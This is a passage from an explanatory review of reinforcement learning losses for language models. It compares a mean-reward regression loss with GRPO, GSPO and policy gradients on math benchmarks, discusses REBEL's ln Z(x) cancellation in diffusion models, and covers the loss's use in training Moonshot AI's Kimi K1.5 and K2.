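The regression beat GRPO by about 4 to 6 points with the 7B model and 10 to 12 points with the 30B model. These ranges cover step sizes of 50, 100 and 200 at 7B, and 10 and 100 at 30B. GSPO did just as well as the regression at 30B, however. GRPO is known to be unstable with mixture-of-experts models, so most of the regression's lead over GRPO at 30B probably reflects GRPO's weakness.

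With a 7B model, an ordinary policy gradient that made only one update on each small batch of new responses was about as accurate as the regression. The regression was faster, taking 0.013 milliseconds per token in total, compared with 0.057 for the policy gradient. Almost all of the difference came from generation, which is more efficient with the larger batches that the regression used. GRPO could use the same large batches, but it lost accuracy.

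These results show that the mean-reward loss works well on moderately old data, but not that it yields more improvement per response than a policy gradient does on new data. The two competitions also have only 60 problems in total, and the middle step size at 7B did worse than the values on either side, so differences of two points are probably noise.

Xu and colleagues did not test REBEL's exact cancellation of ln Z(x) in these experiments, although groups of 16 responses would have allowed it. Yu and colleagues, who are also independent of REBEL's developers, used that cancellation to train diffusion language models on mathematics and planning problems. They report large gains on planning over existing reinforcement learning methods for such models, and competitive results on mathematics. Cancelling shared estimation errors gives the method an advantage with diffusion models that it would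 not have with ordinary language models.

### Use in the Kimi models

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K1.5 and K2 with the mean-reward loss, which is the largest known use of a loss in this family. The success of these models shows that such a loss can work in a large commercial training system. It is weak evidence on whether another loss would have worked better, because a model's quality also depends on its pretraining, data, rewards and amount of reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence about the loss itself because they trained the same starting models with different losses, but they used only mathematical tasks and models with at most 30 billion parameters.
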